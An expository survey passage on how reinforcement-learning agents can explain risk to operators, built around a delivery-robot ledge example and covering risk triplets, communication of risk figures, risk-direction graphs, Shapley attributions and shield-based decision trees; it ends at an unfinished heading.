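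The size of a difference in risk is easy to misread even when the explanation includes it. *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding* presented a treatment's benefit to dentists either in absolute numbers or as a relative reduction. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth. Treatment reduced that number by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. Many dentists who saw the relative figures thought treatment would save 25 or 50 patients in every 100, when the correct numbers were 1 and 2. Absolute numbers helped only slightly, and most dentists got the benefit wrong in both formats. An operator who hears that a new controller makes the ledge "80% safer" could similarly imagine 80 fewer falls in 100 crossings, when the controller actually prevents 4, reducing falls from 5 to 1.

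As for how sure the estimate is, Kaplan and Garrick noticed that someone always asks the analysts how confident they are in their curve. To make the question answerable, they used "frequency" for what many repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of belief. Their fuller definition replaces each single probability with a distribution over the possible frequencies $\phi_i$:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i(\phi_i), x_i)\}.$$

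An analyst can be 90% confident, for example, that a robot falls on no more than 6 crossings in 100. Without a bound like this, an operator can't tell whether a 5% fall rate was estimated from 20 crossings or 2,000.

Kaplan and Garrick also add a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They estimate its probability from the fact that no such accident has happened so far, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. This is good practice, but it fills in only part of the triplet. Two thousand uneventful crossings may show that unforeseen accidents are rare in the conditions the robot has met, but not how bad one would be.

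### Proposals for reinforcement learning

Krajna and colleagues want explanations to meet three requirements, which they call pillars. An explanation should be *proactive*, showing the worst, best and likely consequences of a decision instead of leaving people to work them out. It should take account of the *risk attitudes* of the people involved. It should also include *epistemological constraints*, the limits of the agent's information, computing resources and methods.

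They sketch how this would work for finding the shortest route between two points. If the length of every road is known and fixed, the explanation can consist of the route, a list of the best alternatives and a proof that none is shorter. If travel times vary by chance, they propose simulating many trips and drawing a heat map of where the trips go, with further maps for other first moves. The explanation would also include the distribution of trip lengths from the current position. In another version, an adversary can lengthen one road at each step, so the simulations have to include the adversary's best replies and the reasons for them. If the best policy chooses at random, the explanation has to cover the random choice too, because an average describes many trips and people often make only one.

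For the ledge, this would give the operator two maps to compare, with some of the simulated trips ending at the bottom of the slope. That is better than a single percentage. But the only bad outcome in these examples is a longer trip, so they don't cover failure states or dead ends. They also assume that the agent solves its problem exactly, so they don't really show how to meet the requirement to disclose the agent's own limits. Most agents that people would want explained only approximate a solution. Krajna and colleagues leave those agents to future work, but warn that ignoring their limits can hide missed opportunities, unforeseen risks and even deliberate misconduct that passes for ignorance.

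Dazeley and colleagues use "Broad-XAI" for explanations that combine several levels. The lowest level covers the agent's reaction to what it perceives. Its current goal and "disposition" come next, the latter being a temporary internal condition that can change when, for example, the agent crosses a safety threshold. Higher levels cover what the agent predicts others will do and what it believes society expects of it. At the ledge, the robot has detected wet gravel, and its estimated risk has passed the threshold at which it puts safety before speed. A walker is approaching below, and people expect machines to keep away from footpaths.

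A 124-person study by Anderson, which they cite, suggests that presenting all this at once can overwhelm people. They therefore propose a conversation that starts at the highest, most general level and works down until the listener is satisfied. If a question rests on a false assumption, the agent corrects that first. This order may suit a curious visitor, but it works poorly in danger, because an operator with ten seconds to act would hear about social expectations first and gravel last. It would be safer to begin with what may happen and what the operator can do about it.

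Baier and colleagues classify explanations by whether they explain the sequence of decisions, the algorithm or the environment. By "environment" they mean the surroundings as the agent's model represents them, along with any gaps between model and reality. Explaining the ledge in this sense means describing the robot's estimate of it, which describes the actual hazard only if somebody has checked the model against the hillside. Their open questions include how an agent should account for events that its model left out, how it should explain a change of plan, and when it should give an explanation at all. Timing can determine whether an explanation of risk is useful, since a warning about loose gravel helps an operator only if it comes before the robot is on the ledge.

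### Whose attitude to risk?

Krajna and colleagues observe that most research assumes a neutral attitude to risk, mainly because that is simplest to compute. An explanation that doesn't mention the agent's attitude can mislead people about the risk.

Suppose a bonus raises the return from a safe trip along the ledge from 10 to 12. The ledge's average return is then 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × (−50) = 8.9, compared with 7 for the park, so a robot that maximises the average takes the ledge. A robot that maximises CVaR over the worst 10% of trips still goes through the park, because the ledge's CVaR is −19. It would take the ledge only if CVaR covered more than the worst 62% of trips. This is a simple case of the sensitivity analysis that Krajna and colleagues recommend, and it shows an operator how cautious the robot has to be before it gives up the bonus.

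The two robots predict the same outcomes for the ledge and differ only in how much weight they give the bad trips. If the cautious one calls the ledge "too risky", a listener may conclude that the ledge has become more dangerous. If the neutral one calls it "the better route", the listener doesn't learn that five trips in 100 end in a fall.

People have their own attitudes to risk. A courier firm that makes thousands of trips can reasonably go by the average, but a customer sending one irreplaceable parcel may not want to, and the walker on the footpath gets none of the bonus. The explanation should therefore give the outcomes and their frequencies separately from the agent's ranking of the routes, so that people can judge for themselves. Kaplan and Garrick took a similar view of choosing between two designs. They noted that analysts could reduce each risk curve to a single score, but wondered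 whether it would be better to show people both curves and the difference in price, and ask whether the difference was worth paying.

### How people read words and numbers

Most experiments on how people understand risks come from medicine, and they give good reason not to describe a risk in words alone. In European drug information, a "common" side effect affects 1–10% of people and a "rare" one 0.01–0.1%, according to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read "common" estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. The patients who read "rare" thus overestimated the risk at least 180-fold, and even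 those who saw a number overestimated it considerably.

People disagree about what even "certain" and "never" mean. HCPLive reports that Woloshin and colleagues found only 80.3% of people took "certain" to mean 100 out of 100, and only 67.8% took "never" to mean none. "Unlikely" leaves far more room for interpretation. People can also underestimate a risk when it is given as a number. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients often regard a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. An operator could dismiss "5%" in the same way unless the explanation also gives the figure for the park and describes the fall.

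Many researchers recommend *natural frequencies*, which are counts of cases in place of percentages. Their advantage is clearest when people must combine several figures. Suppose the ground is loose on 5% of crossings, and a sensor raises an alarm on 90% of those but also on 10% of crossings over firm ground. The chance that the ground is loose when the alarm sounds is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%.$$

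In counts, the ground is loose on 50 of 1,000 crossings, and the alarm sounds on 45 of these. It also sounds on 95 of the other 950. So 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, which is again about 32%, and the reader needs no formula. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people solved such problems with counts and only 4% with probabilities. About three quarters of people therefore still failed with counts. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports a study of 342 students in which counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

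The case for counts over percentages is weaker for a single figure. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 3,000 American adults to drug information in one of five numerical formats. The average scores were between 13 and 14 out of 18, so the format can't have made much difference. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) discusses a similar conflict between a Cochrane review that favoured natural frequencies and a journal article that did not, and traces it to different definitions of the term. The alarm example suggests why the definition matters. Using counts there spares the reader most of the arithmetic, whereas "5 in 100" is just another way of writing 5%.

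Even so, some groups may benefit from simple counts. In a small randomised trial, *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People’s Comprehension* found that less educated readers remembered exact figures worse than others when they saw percentages, but not when they saw natural frequencies. Everyone grasped the gist about equally well. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* found that 61–65% of cancer patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, while 36% understood those with large ones. But *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "1 in X" form itself changes how likely an event seems. A sensible compromise is for the robot to give the risk of each route as a count out of 100.

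Wording seems to affect experts too. Researchers in Geneva sent questionnaires to all 1,431 of the city's doctors and to 1,121 recent hospital patients, and 56% of the doctors and 65% of the patients replied. Some read that a new drug had a survival rate of 96%, against 94% for the old one, and others read the same result expressed as deaths. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that the framing biased doctors about as much as patients, and that people judged most accurately when they saw survival, deaths and the relative reduction together. A safety engineer may therefore need to see both "95 arrive" and "5 fall" as much as a passer-by does.

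A clearer explanation can also reduce confidence. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial in which 329 people saw the accuracy of a medical test in two formats. They rated natural frequencies much easier to understand than odds and likelihood ratios (median ratings of 19 and −15), but considered the test less accurate when they saw natural frequencies (−12, against 8). Designers who choose explanations by how much trust they produce might therefore choose the one that is harder to understand. The trial compared formats, so it did not test whether stating a range such as "4 to 6 in 100" would make people trust a robot less.

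These experiments concerned drugs, diseases and medical tests, not agents. Mistakes about vague words, base rates and framing probably carry over, because they arise from the wording and the arithmetic, but it is harder to say how large they would be. A patient typically reads a leaflet about a drug once, while an operator may see the same warning every day, watch what happens next and learn what "5 in 100" looks like. The operator may also have only seconds to read it. Baier and colleagues note that people readily attribute intentions to systems that make sequences of decisions, so some may see a 5% failure rate as carelessness by the robot. Reading a number more accurately also does not guarantee a better decision. Ancker and colleagues found far stronger evidence that formats change perceptions than that they change behaviour.

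### An explanation of the ledge route

Suppose the robot is back on its original reward, without the bonus, and turns towards the park. The operator asks why it isn't taking the ledge. The explanation below starts with what an operator in a hurry needs and gives the details afterwards. It covers the hazard, the estimate and the rule separately.

> The robot is going through the park because it falls on about 5 of every 100 trips along the ledge, and your safety limit is 2. You can override the limit until the robot passes the gate, after which the path is too narrow for it to turn back. About a minute past the gate, it reaches loose gravel. Out of 100 crossings, 90 pass without a slide. On the other 10, the robot slides onto a shelf, and on five of those it goes over the edge, which destroys the robot and the parcel. One of those five falls sends stones onto the public footpath, where they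 could kill someone. Once the robot is on the shelf, no command improves its chances, but you can still warn people below. The park route takes 12 minutes longer, and the robot has never fallen in 2,000 trips there. The ledge figures come from 2,000 full crossings by this robot with its present software, and the true rate is probably between 4 and 6 falls in 100. None of the crossings took place in frost, so the rate on ice could be much higher. A more careful controller could reduce the rate to about 1 in 100, but the gravel would still be there. The two routes earn the same score on average, so your limit decided the choice. You may find it too strict if you care only about the average over many trips, though people who use the footpath may think it allows too much risk.

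## Which features of a situation make it risky?

In the ledge example, the operator learns that the robot slides on loose gravel. Finding that out takes some analysis, because a robot may record dozens of features at every moment, and a list of falls doesn't make it obvious whether the ground, the slope or the robot's speed matters most. Davoodi and Komeili's 2021 method uses a log of past trips to estimate which features of the robot's current state would bring failure closer if they went up or down.

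### From a log to a direction of risk

The log only has to record which state followed which. It can come from the agent's own training or from another agent in the same environment, because the method doesn't use the policy. Davoodi and Komeili turn the log into a graph in which each node is a group of similar states. An arrow runs from one node to another if at least one recorded action led from a state in the first to a state in the second.

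Then they mark the risky nodes. They start with every node that contains a failure state, then mark any node whose arrows all lead to marked nodes. They repeat this second step until it adds nothing new. Judging by the log, the added nodes are dead ends.

Suppose the delivery robot's log yields five nodes. The park borders both ends of the ledge, and no robot has left the shelf yet.

| Node | Where its arrows lead | Result |
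|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the slope | Nowhere | Marked at the start, as a failure |
| Lip of the shelf | Bottom | Marked on pass 1 |
| Shelf | Lip | Marked on pass 2 |
| Ledge | Shelf, park | Unmarked |
| Park | Park, ledge | Unmarked |

The lip's only arrow leads to the bottom, so pass 1 marks the lip. The shelf's only arrow leads to the lip, so pass 2 marks the shelf. The ledge has an arrow to the park as well as one to the shelf, so it stays unmarked. A further pass changes nothing.

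To explain a state, Davoodi and Komeili find the node closest to it and collect every node within $n$ steps. From the ledge with $n = 2$, these are the ledge, the park, the shelf and the lip. They then fit a linear model that separates the marked nodes from the unmarked ones by their features $x_1, \dots, x_k$:

$$\text{score}(x) = b + g_1 x_1 + \dots + g_k x_k.$$

The weights $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are the *direction of risk*. If tilt has a large positive weight, the more tilted reachable states tend to be the risky ones. If distance from the edge has a negative weight, the risky states tend to be close to the edge.

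When none of the collected nodes is marked, the model has nothing to separate, so it gives no direction. From the park with $n = 1$, the robot can reach only the park and the ledge, so the method finds no risk. With $n = 2$, the robot can also reach the shelf.

### Choices behind the weights

A weight is useful only if people can act on it. Davoodi and Komeili therefore want explanations to use *actionable features*, which they define as features that a person can imagine changing, fairly predictably, by some sequence of actions. A walking robot's joint angle is actionable, but its laser distance readings are not. Those readings had some of the largest weights in one of their tests, yet they didn't show why the robot might fall. If an environment has no actionable features, the engineers have to construct some.

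The *radius* of a node determines how different two states can be and still share it. If the radius is too small, no two runs share a node. Every state in a failed run, including the first, then looks like a dead end, because the log contains no other route from it. If the radius is too large, the graph merges states that differ in important ways. If the ledge and the shelf were a single node, it would have an arrow to the park, and the shelf would no longer count as a dead end. Davoodi and Komeili found that results mostly changed gradually with the radius.

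The explanations were more sensitive to $n$. A low $n$ delays the explanation until the agent is almost in trouble, while a high $n$ makes it describe states too far away to be very informative about the current one. The best value depends on how much a single action changes the state, and Davoodi and Komeili report that the useful range was small but easy to find.

### A walker, a lander, a grid and a hospital

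Davoodi and Komeili's main test used the two-legged walker. About 600,000 recorded transitions produced roughly 150,000 nodes, about 900 of which were risky. In one state, the angle and speed of the front leg's hip joint had the largest weights among the actionable features. They took this to mean that swinging the leg further and faster would make the walker fall forward, which is physically sensible.

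They also compared three walkers trained for about 130,000, 320,000 and 700,000 epochs, counting how many steps each was from the nearest risky node. The counts differed noticeably, which is some evidence that the marking works, but not that the weights pick out the right features.

The lunar lander, a simulated spacecraft, produced a smaller graph of about 4,000 nodes, about 300 of which were dead ends. Only a crash counted as a failure, so a gentle landing in the wrong place carried no risk, even though the mission failed. During one run by a barely trained lander, the direction of risk almost completely reversed for a while. Davoodi and Komeili attribute this to a change in tilt. A craft is in danger of tipping further toward whichever side it leans.

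The reversal is a good argument for explaining one state at a time, since an average over the run could have cancelled it out. It also exposes a weakness of linear models. If a craft can tip over either way, the risky states lie on both sides of level, and a linear model may give tilt a weight near zero, as if it didn't matter. Davoodi and Komeili leave environments with several distinct areas of risk to future work. A decision tree can test each side separately, and Rieder and colleagues use trees to sort states into risk categories.

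The third test compared the method with LIME, a popular way of explaining any machine-learning model. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to the results. The test environment was a map of tiles with walls and deadly lava. The agent could see 25 tiles at a time, but Davoodi and Komeili used its x and y coordinates as features instead of the tiles, because advice to make a tile "more lava and less wall" would be useless.

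For LIME, they generated trial positions by shifting each coordinate by a separate random amount of up to three tiles in either direction. They discarded positions inside walls and labelled the rest 1 if they were lava and 0 if not. The resulting weights were 53.74 for x and 0 for y, which put the danger to the agent's right. There was lava there, but walls blocked the agent's path to it. Their own method found no risky node within ten steps, so it gave no direction of risk.

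This shows why an explanation should consider only states the agent can reach. The comparison favored the graph, though, because the labels given to LIME contained no information about routes, and the paper itself calls the case extreme. The map was also easy to graph. It had only 42 nodes, so a million random moves would reveal practically every route, and a missing arrow meant that no route existed. On a hillside, an arrow may be missing only because nobody has gone that way yet.

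For the hospital test, they built a graph from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, with 47 health features for every four hours of a patient's stay. Some patients died after passing through much the same states as others who recovered, so a yes-or-no mark would not do. They gave each node a score instead. A node that included deaths started at 0.5 plus half the share of its records that were deaths, and every other node started at 0. They then updated all the scores 50 times:

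$$R_{i+1}(s) = (1 - l)\,R_i(s) + l\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k V(s,k)\,R_i(k)^2}{\sum_k V(s,k)}},$$

where $V(s,k)$ is the number of recorded transitions from node $s$ to node $k$, and $l$ is 0.01. Risk thus seeps backwards from the deaths, and common transitions count for more than rare ones.

The score is not a chance of dying. Suppose every patient recorded in one node went straight on to a second node, which contained only deaths and kept its score of 1. After 50 updates, the first node would score 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39, and a node four hours earlier that led only to the first would score about 0.09, even though every patient in both nodes died.

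Davoodi and Komeili plotted the scores of two patients, and the one who died had a high score before death. They did not claim success because they had no robust way to check the result. They were right to be cautious, also because most patients' paths through the graph can seldom have crossed. About 270,000 recorded states produced 170,000 nodes, or 1.6 states per node. If the patient who died was also in the graph, which seems likely, the score may partly reflect that patient's own death.

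### What the weights leave out

Suppose that one robot in 200 crawls from the shelf back to the ledge. The shelf now has an arrow to an unmarked node, so it is no longer a dead end, just as if 199 of the 200 had escaped. Except in the sepsis version, the method doesn't account for how often each transition happens. Davoodi and Komeili also leave actions out of the graph, so it doesn't distinguish a lucky bounce from a manoeuvre the robot could choose. The marking will therefore tend to understate the danger where chance matters a great deal. It can also overstate the danger when data are scarce. If the data included only three crossings and all ended in falls, the whole ledge would be a dead end.

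The weights also show correlation, not cause. The shelf is lower than the ledge, so altitude would get a negative weight, but a ledge ten metres further up the hill would be no safer. Similarly, if the robot tends to fall late in the day, when its battery happens to be low, battery charge could get a large weight. An operator might then recharge the robot before each crossing and find that it falls just as often. Changing one feature in a simulator, keeping the rest fixed and counting the falls would test whether that feature affects the risk. Davoodi and Komeili did not run this test or a user study. They judged the explanations by their own knowledge of walkers and landers.

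The method gives a skilled robot and a clumsy one the same weights in the same state, so the paper's claim that it explains the actions of any agent is too strong.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also uses a linear score, but computes it from signals inside the robot's policy. The score splits exactly into one contribution per concept. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the signal for closing the gripper came on before the signal for having the bowl within reach, and the signal for a grasped bowl never came on. The explanation describes only what the policy represented, not the bowl itself. Davoodi and Komeili's weights describe the surroundings, but can't show what the policy represented.

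### Dividing a number among features

Another family of methods takes a number the system has already computed and divides it among the features. Suppose a risk critic estimates a 5% chance of a fall when the robot is on the ledge and the ground is wet, compared with an average of 1% over all the states the robot visits. These methods calculate how much of the extra 4 percentage points each feature accounts for.

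*Shapley values* answer this with a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Say the critic's average estimate is 3% when only the location is known and 2% when only the wetness is. Learning the location first adds 2 points, and learning it after the wetness adds 3, so location gets the average, 2.5. Wetness adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes last, so it gets 1.5. The shares add up to 4. In general, feature $i$ receives

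$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|N| - |C| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(C)$ is the result when only the features in $C$ are known. No other rule meets Shapley's conditions of fairness, which include that the shares add up to the total and that a feature which never changes the result gets nothing.

The rule settles how to divide a number, but someone still has to choose the number. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three options:

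- **Behaviour:** the probability that the agent takes a particular action. A feature gets credit if hiding it from the agent would change that probability.
- **Outcome:** the return the agent goes on to get. A feature gets credit if hiding it in the present state would make the agent act differently and so do better or worse.
- **Prediction:** an estimate of that return. A feature gets credit for moving the estimate, while the agent carries on exactly as before.

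In their example, a car turns right at a junction because a road sign points that way. The sign affects the car's behaviour but not the outcome, because the road to the left is just as short.

Several earlier researchers had applied the SHAP software package to an agent's value function to explain the agent. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, used a grid of four squares to show why this can mislead. The best move in every square is north, and the values are 8 in the bottom two squares and 9 in the top two. With neither coordinate known, the predicted return is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8 whether or not the column is known, so SHAP gives the row −0.5. But the agent would go north even if the row were hidden from it, so the row contributes 0 to the outcome.

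The reverse happens in noughts and crosses. When the opponent has two marks in a line, the agent must block the third square or lose. A perfect player always blocks, so every game against a perfect opponent ends in a draw and the predicted return is always 0. Attributing the prediction therefore gives no credit to any square, including the two that create the threat, whereas attributing the outcome gives those two the most credit.

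### What attribution can show about risk

In most tasks, the return mixes danger with time, fuel and success, but in Beechey and colleagues' version of Minesweeper it depends only on danger. The agent gets −1 for opening a mine, which ends the game, and 0 for everything else, so the value of a state is minus the probability of hitting a mine. In one game, the numbered square that gave the only clue to the second mine's location contributed most to the outcome. Opened squares raised the predicted return, and unopened ones lowered it.

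An operator who wants to know what looks dangerous needs an explanation of the prediction, which identifies the unopened squares. To learn what information keeps the agent out of trouble, the operator needs an explanation of the outcome, which identifies the clue. On the hillside, the first explanation might identify wet gravel, and the second might identify the sensor that detects it.

Attributing the choice of action to features of the situation doesn't answer either question. A robot may turn towards the park because of the gravel, the parcel's address or a weak radio signal, and a large share for any of these shows only that it influenced the turn. Attributing the reward estimate behind the choice is little better. In *SafeRL-Lite*, Mishra, Phung and colleagues (2025) present a software library that combines safety constraints with SHAP explanations. They tested it on an agent that balances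 a pole on a moving cart, under a rule limiting the cart's speed. The library applies SHAP to the estimated return of a fixed action. Pole angle had the highest average attribution, at 0.416, followed by the pole's velocity at 0.312. The cart's velocity, which the rule limited, came third at 0.192.

This is a reasonable account of what matters for keeping a pole upright, but it does not explain the safety rule or how close the cart was to breaking it. The agent's reward included a penalty for violations, so some of the 0.192 may reflect the rule, but we can't tell how much. The labels may also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues list pole angle as the first feature, but in the standard version of this task it is the cart's position.

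A risk critic estimates safety cost instead of reward, so its estimate is a better one to divide among the features of a situation. A developer could then see whether the critic relies on sensible features. If most of the ledge's 5% were attributed to the time of day, the critic would probably have learned a coincidence in its training data.

The shares would still describe the critic's estimate, which can differ from the actual risk on the hillside. If the critic wrongly rated dry gravel as deadly, Shapley values would divide that wrong estimate among the features. The 1.5 points for wetness don't mean that drying the ground would prevent that many falls. They also don't explain why the robot turned away, because Shefin and colleagues train their critic separately from the policy.

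A very good policy causes the same problem as the perfect player. If the robot always brakes in time, an accurate critic of its behaviour will estimate almost no risk anywhere, leaving hardly any to divide among the features, even though the gravel is the reason the robot brakes. The developer would have to attribute the outcome instead, using the probability of a fall in place of the return. Beechey and colleagues say their framework extends to outcomes other than return.

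Attribution could also be used to explain a dangerous habit. *BXRL* (2026) defines a measure of a simulated driver's collision behaviour, based on six hand-picked moments when steering or speeding up led to a crash two steps later, and proposes it as a target for future explanation methods. Attributing this measure to features of the situation would show which ones lead the driver into those crashes, though six moments can't represent all the ways to crash. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) instead feeds attributions back into training to guide what the agent learns.

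Attribution also depends on how a method fills in the features it treats as unknown. SHAP fills them in as if all features were independent, which can produce impossible states, such as a robot at the park's coordinates with the ledge under its wheels. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by averaging over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. However, their method can give credit to a feature the critic ignores. For example, if a humidity reading always rises when the gravel is wet, the reading may get some of the credit for the wet gravel.

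The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of feature subsets doubles with each new feature. The walker's 24 features have nearly 17 million subsets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train a model to predict the Shapley values for any state, and can keep updating it as the agent changes. Explanations then take much less computation, but the operator gets only a learned approximation of how each feature contributed to the critic's estimate. The critic is also learned, so both the approximation and the estimate could be wrong.

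Averaging attributions over all the states the agent visits doesn't produce a useful summary either. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's contributions to behaviour and to prediction average exactly zero over those states. If a developer averaged the critic's attributions over a month of ordinary trips, wet gravel would score 0, the same as the colour of the parcel. To be useful, the average would have to cover only selected states, such as those just before a slide.

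Even specialists can misread Shapley values. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues report that they mistakenly swapped the contributions of the x and y coordinates when interpreting a taxi example in 2023. They had also based their explanation on only some of the feature combinations, although a Shapley value averages over all of them. They warn that the values do not reveal causes and call for user studies of whether people can use them.

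## Which actions are dangerous, and what would follow from them?

Attribution can show a developer that wet gravel raised the critic's estimate, but an operator watching the robot at the gate needs to know whether going on is dangerous and how it could end in a fall. Rieder and colleagues address both questions for agents with a shield. They compute a failure probability for every action in every state, and use decision trees and a diagram of what could follow to explain each action the shield blocks.

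### A risk for every action

The calculation needs a *world model*, which lists the states, the actions available in each and the probability of every next state. It also needs a formal statement of what must never happen, such as the robot reaching the bottom of the slope. An algorithm then works backwards from the failure states. If $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the risk of that action over the next $h$ steps is

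$$\mathrm{risk}(s, a, h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\mathrm{risk}(s', h-1),$$

where the risk of a state is its smallest achievable failure probability.

Suppose it has rained on the hillside. A robot that goes on from the gate reaches the narrow stretch 98% of the time and slides straight onto the shelf 2% of the time. Even with the best driving, 6% of robots on the narrow stretch slide onto the shelf, and half of the robots on the shelf go over. The risk of going over is therefore 50% from the shelf and 3% from the narrow stretch. For a robot that goes on from the gate, the risk is 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 3.9%.

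If the limit is 2%, a state is *safe* when every action is within the limit, *critical* when only some are, and *dangerous* when none are but nothing has gone wrong yet. In the paper, *unsafe* means a failure state.

| Place, after rain | Risk of going on | Risk of turning back | Class | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0 | 0 | Safe | Either |
| Gate | 3.9% | 0 | Critical | Turning back |
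| Narrow stretch | 3% | 10% | Dangerous | Going on |
| Shelf | 50% | 60% | Dangerous | Going on |
| Bottom of the slope | – | – | Unsafe | Nothing |

The narrow stretch and the shelf are both classed as "dangerous", although a fall is nearly 17 times as likely from the shelf. A dead end, where a fall is certain, would be in the same class. An operator who hears only the class can't tell whether to wait or to clear the footpath, so the explanation should also include the probability.

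In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action. On the narrow stretch, it therefore sends the robot forward, even though it would have blocked that path at the gate. An operator could easily mistake this for a malfunction. Engineers can instead choose a fixed fallback, such as braking, which is easier to predict but may be riskier.

### Explaining a blocked action

Rieder and colleagues illustrate their explanations with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. An operator asks why the car isn't allowed to keep its speed. Engineers have already built a decision tree that sorts all states into the four classes, and it classifies this state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second tree covers only the states in the same leaf and shows which actions are still allowed. According to this tree, the car may only brake when the obstacle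 is less than 5 metres away.

If the operator still wants to know what is wrong with keeping the same speed, the system draws an *execution tree* showing what could follow. After one step the car would be at position 5. From there it would hit the obstacle within two more steps, even if it braked.

The tree of states classifies every state as the shield does. Models that imitate an agent rarely achieve this fidelity. But the trees explain only the shield, not how the agent chooses among the actions the shield permits. If the robot turns back at the gate when the shield would have let it wait there, the trees don't explain why.

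To build the execution tree, the algorithm takes the blocked action once and then the safest available action at every later step. It finds the most probable path to failure, then the next most probable, and stops when their combined probability exceeds the limit. Paths that begin the same way share a branch.

At the rainy gate, the most probable path leads to the narrow stretch, then to the shelf and over the edge, with a probability of 0.98 × 0.06 × 0.5, or 2.9%. That already exceeds the 2% limit, so the algorithm stops before including the direct slide from the gate to the shelf, which would add another percentage point. The operator therefore sees enough risk to justify the block, but the explanation understates the total.

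The same caution applies to the paper's main worked case, Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles with holes in it. Each move has a 0.05 probability of going in a different direction. The limit on the probability of reaching a hole is 0.075, with no restriction on the number of steps. At position (6,7), the shield blocks a move north, and the execution tree shows paths to a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, half a percentage point above the limit.

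The 0.08 is a lower bound on the risk of moving north, because the algorithm stopped searching once the total passed 0.075. A much riskier move could produce a similar total if its risk were spread over many unlikely paths. The shield already calculates the full risk, so the designers could print it beside the tree. Without it, an operator can't tell a move that barely exceeds the limit from one that nearly always ends in a hole.

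For dangerous tiles, the tree of actions amounts to nearly usable advice, which is to go east if no hole is too near on that side, and otherwise to head for the nearest safe tile.

### How small are the trees?

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree. They compared their trees with the shield's lookup table and with a single decision tree for the whole shield. They did this in a highway simulation and in one where an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway.

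| Test | Entries in lookup table | Nodes in single tree | Nodes in tree of states | Nodes in tree of actions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

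The reduction in tree size is largest on the three-lane highway with variable speed, where a tree of 57 nodes and others that average 45.1 replace a single tree of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this case, just under 70 and 36, but about the same total. With fixed speeds there is practically no reduction. An operator who needs both levels has 10 nodes to read instead of 7 on two lanes, and 19.5 instead of 18 on three lanes. On the slippery taxiway, the operator has 38 instead of 37.

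Some trees are also much larger than average. In the two-lane case with variable speed, one tree of actions has 81 nodes while all the others are small. An operator who asks about that part of the road gets a much longer explanation than they would expect from the average of 33.

Node count may be the wrong comparison, because an operator who asks about one situation reads only a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf. A binary tree with 555 nodes has 278 leaves, so if it were perfectly balanced, reaching an answer would take about eight yes-or-no questions. The two smaller trees would take about five each. Real trees are lopsided, so the true figures will differ, but it's quite possible that splitting the tree saves the operator no reading. Splitting helps most when the operator only wants to know whether the situation is critical and can stop after the tree of states.

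Much of the compression comes from features that people supplied. One highway feature is the distance left before the car breaks the rule if it accelerates. This feature already contains a small prediction of the danger, so the tree only has to compare it with a number. That makes the explanation easier to read, and the feature is the actionable kind that Davoodi and Komeili recommend. However, somebody has to know which features to define. On the three-lane highway, the tree grew because the car can sometimes escape by changing lanes and then braking. Rieder and colleagues say that a feature for these special cases would shrink the tree drastically, but that defining it would take more detailed knowledge of driving.

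The explanations also get longer where an operator would presumably need the most help. In random Frozen Lake grids with holes on about 4% of the tiles, all the trees stayed small, even on very large grids. With holes on 20% of the tiles, the trees grew because nearby holes interact, which makes the boundary between critical and dangerous tiles hard to describe.

### What the shield takes for granted

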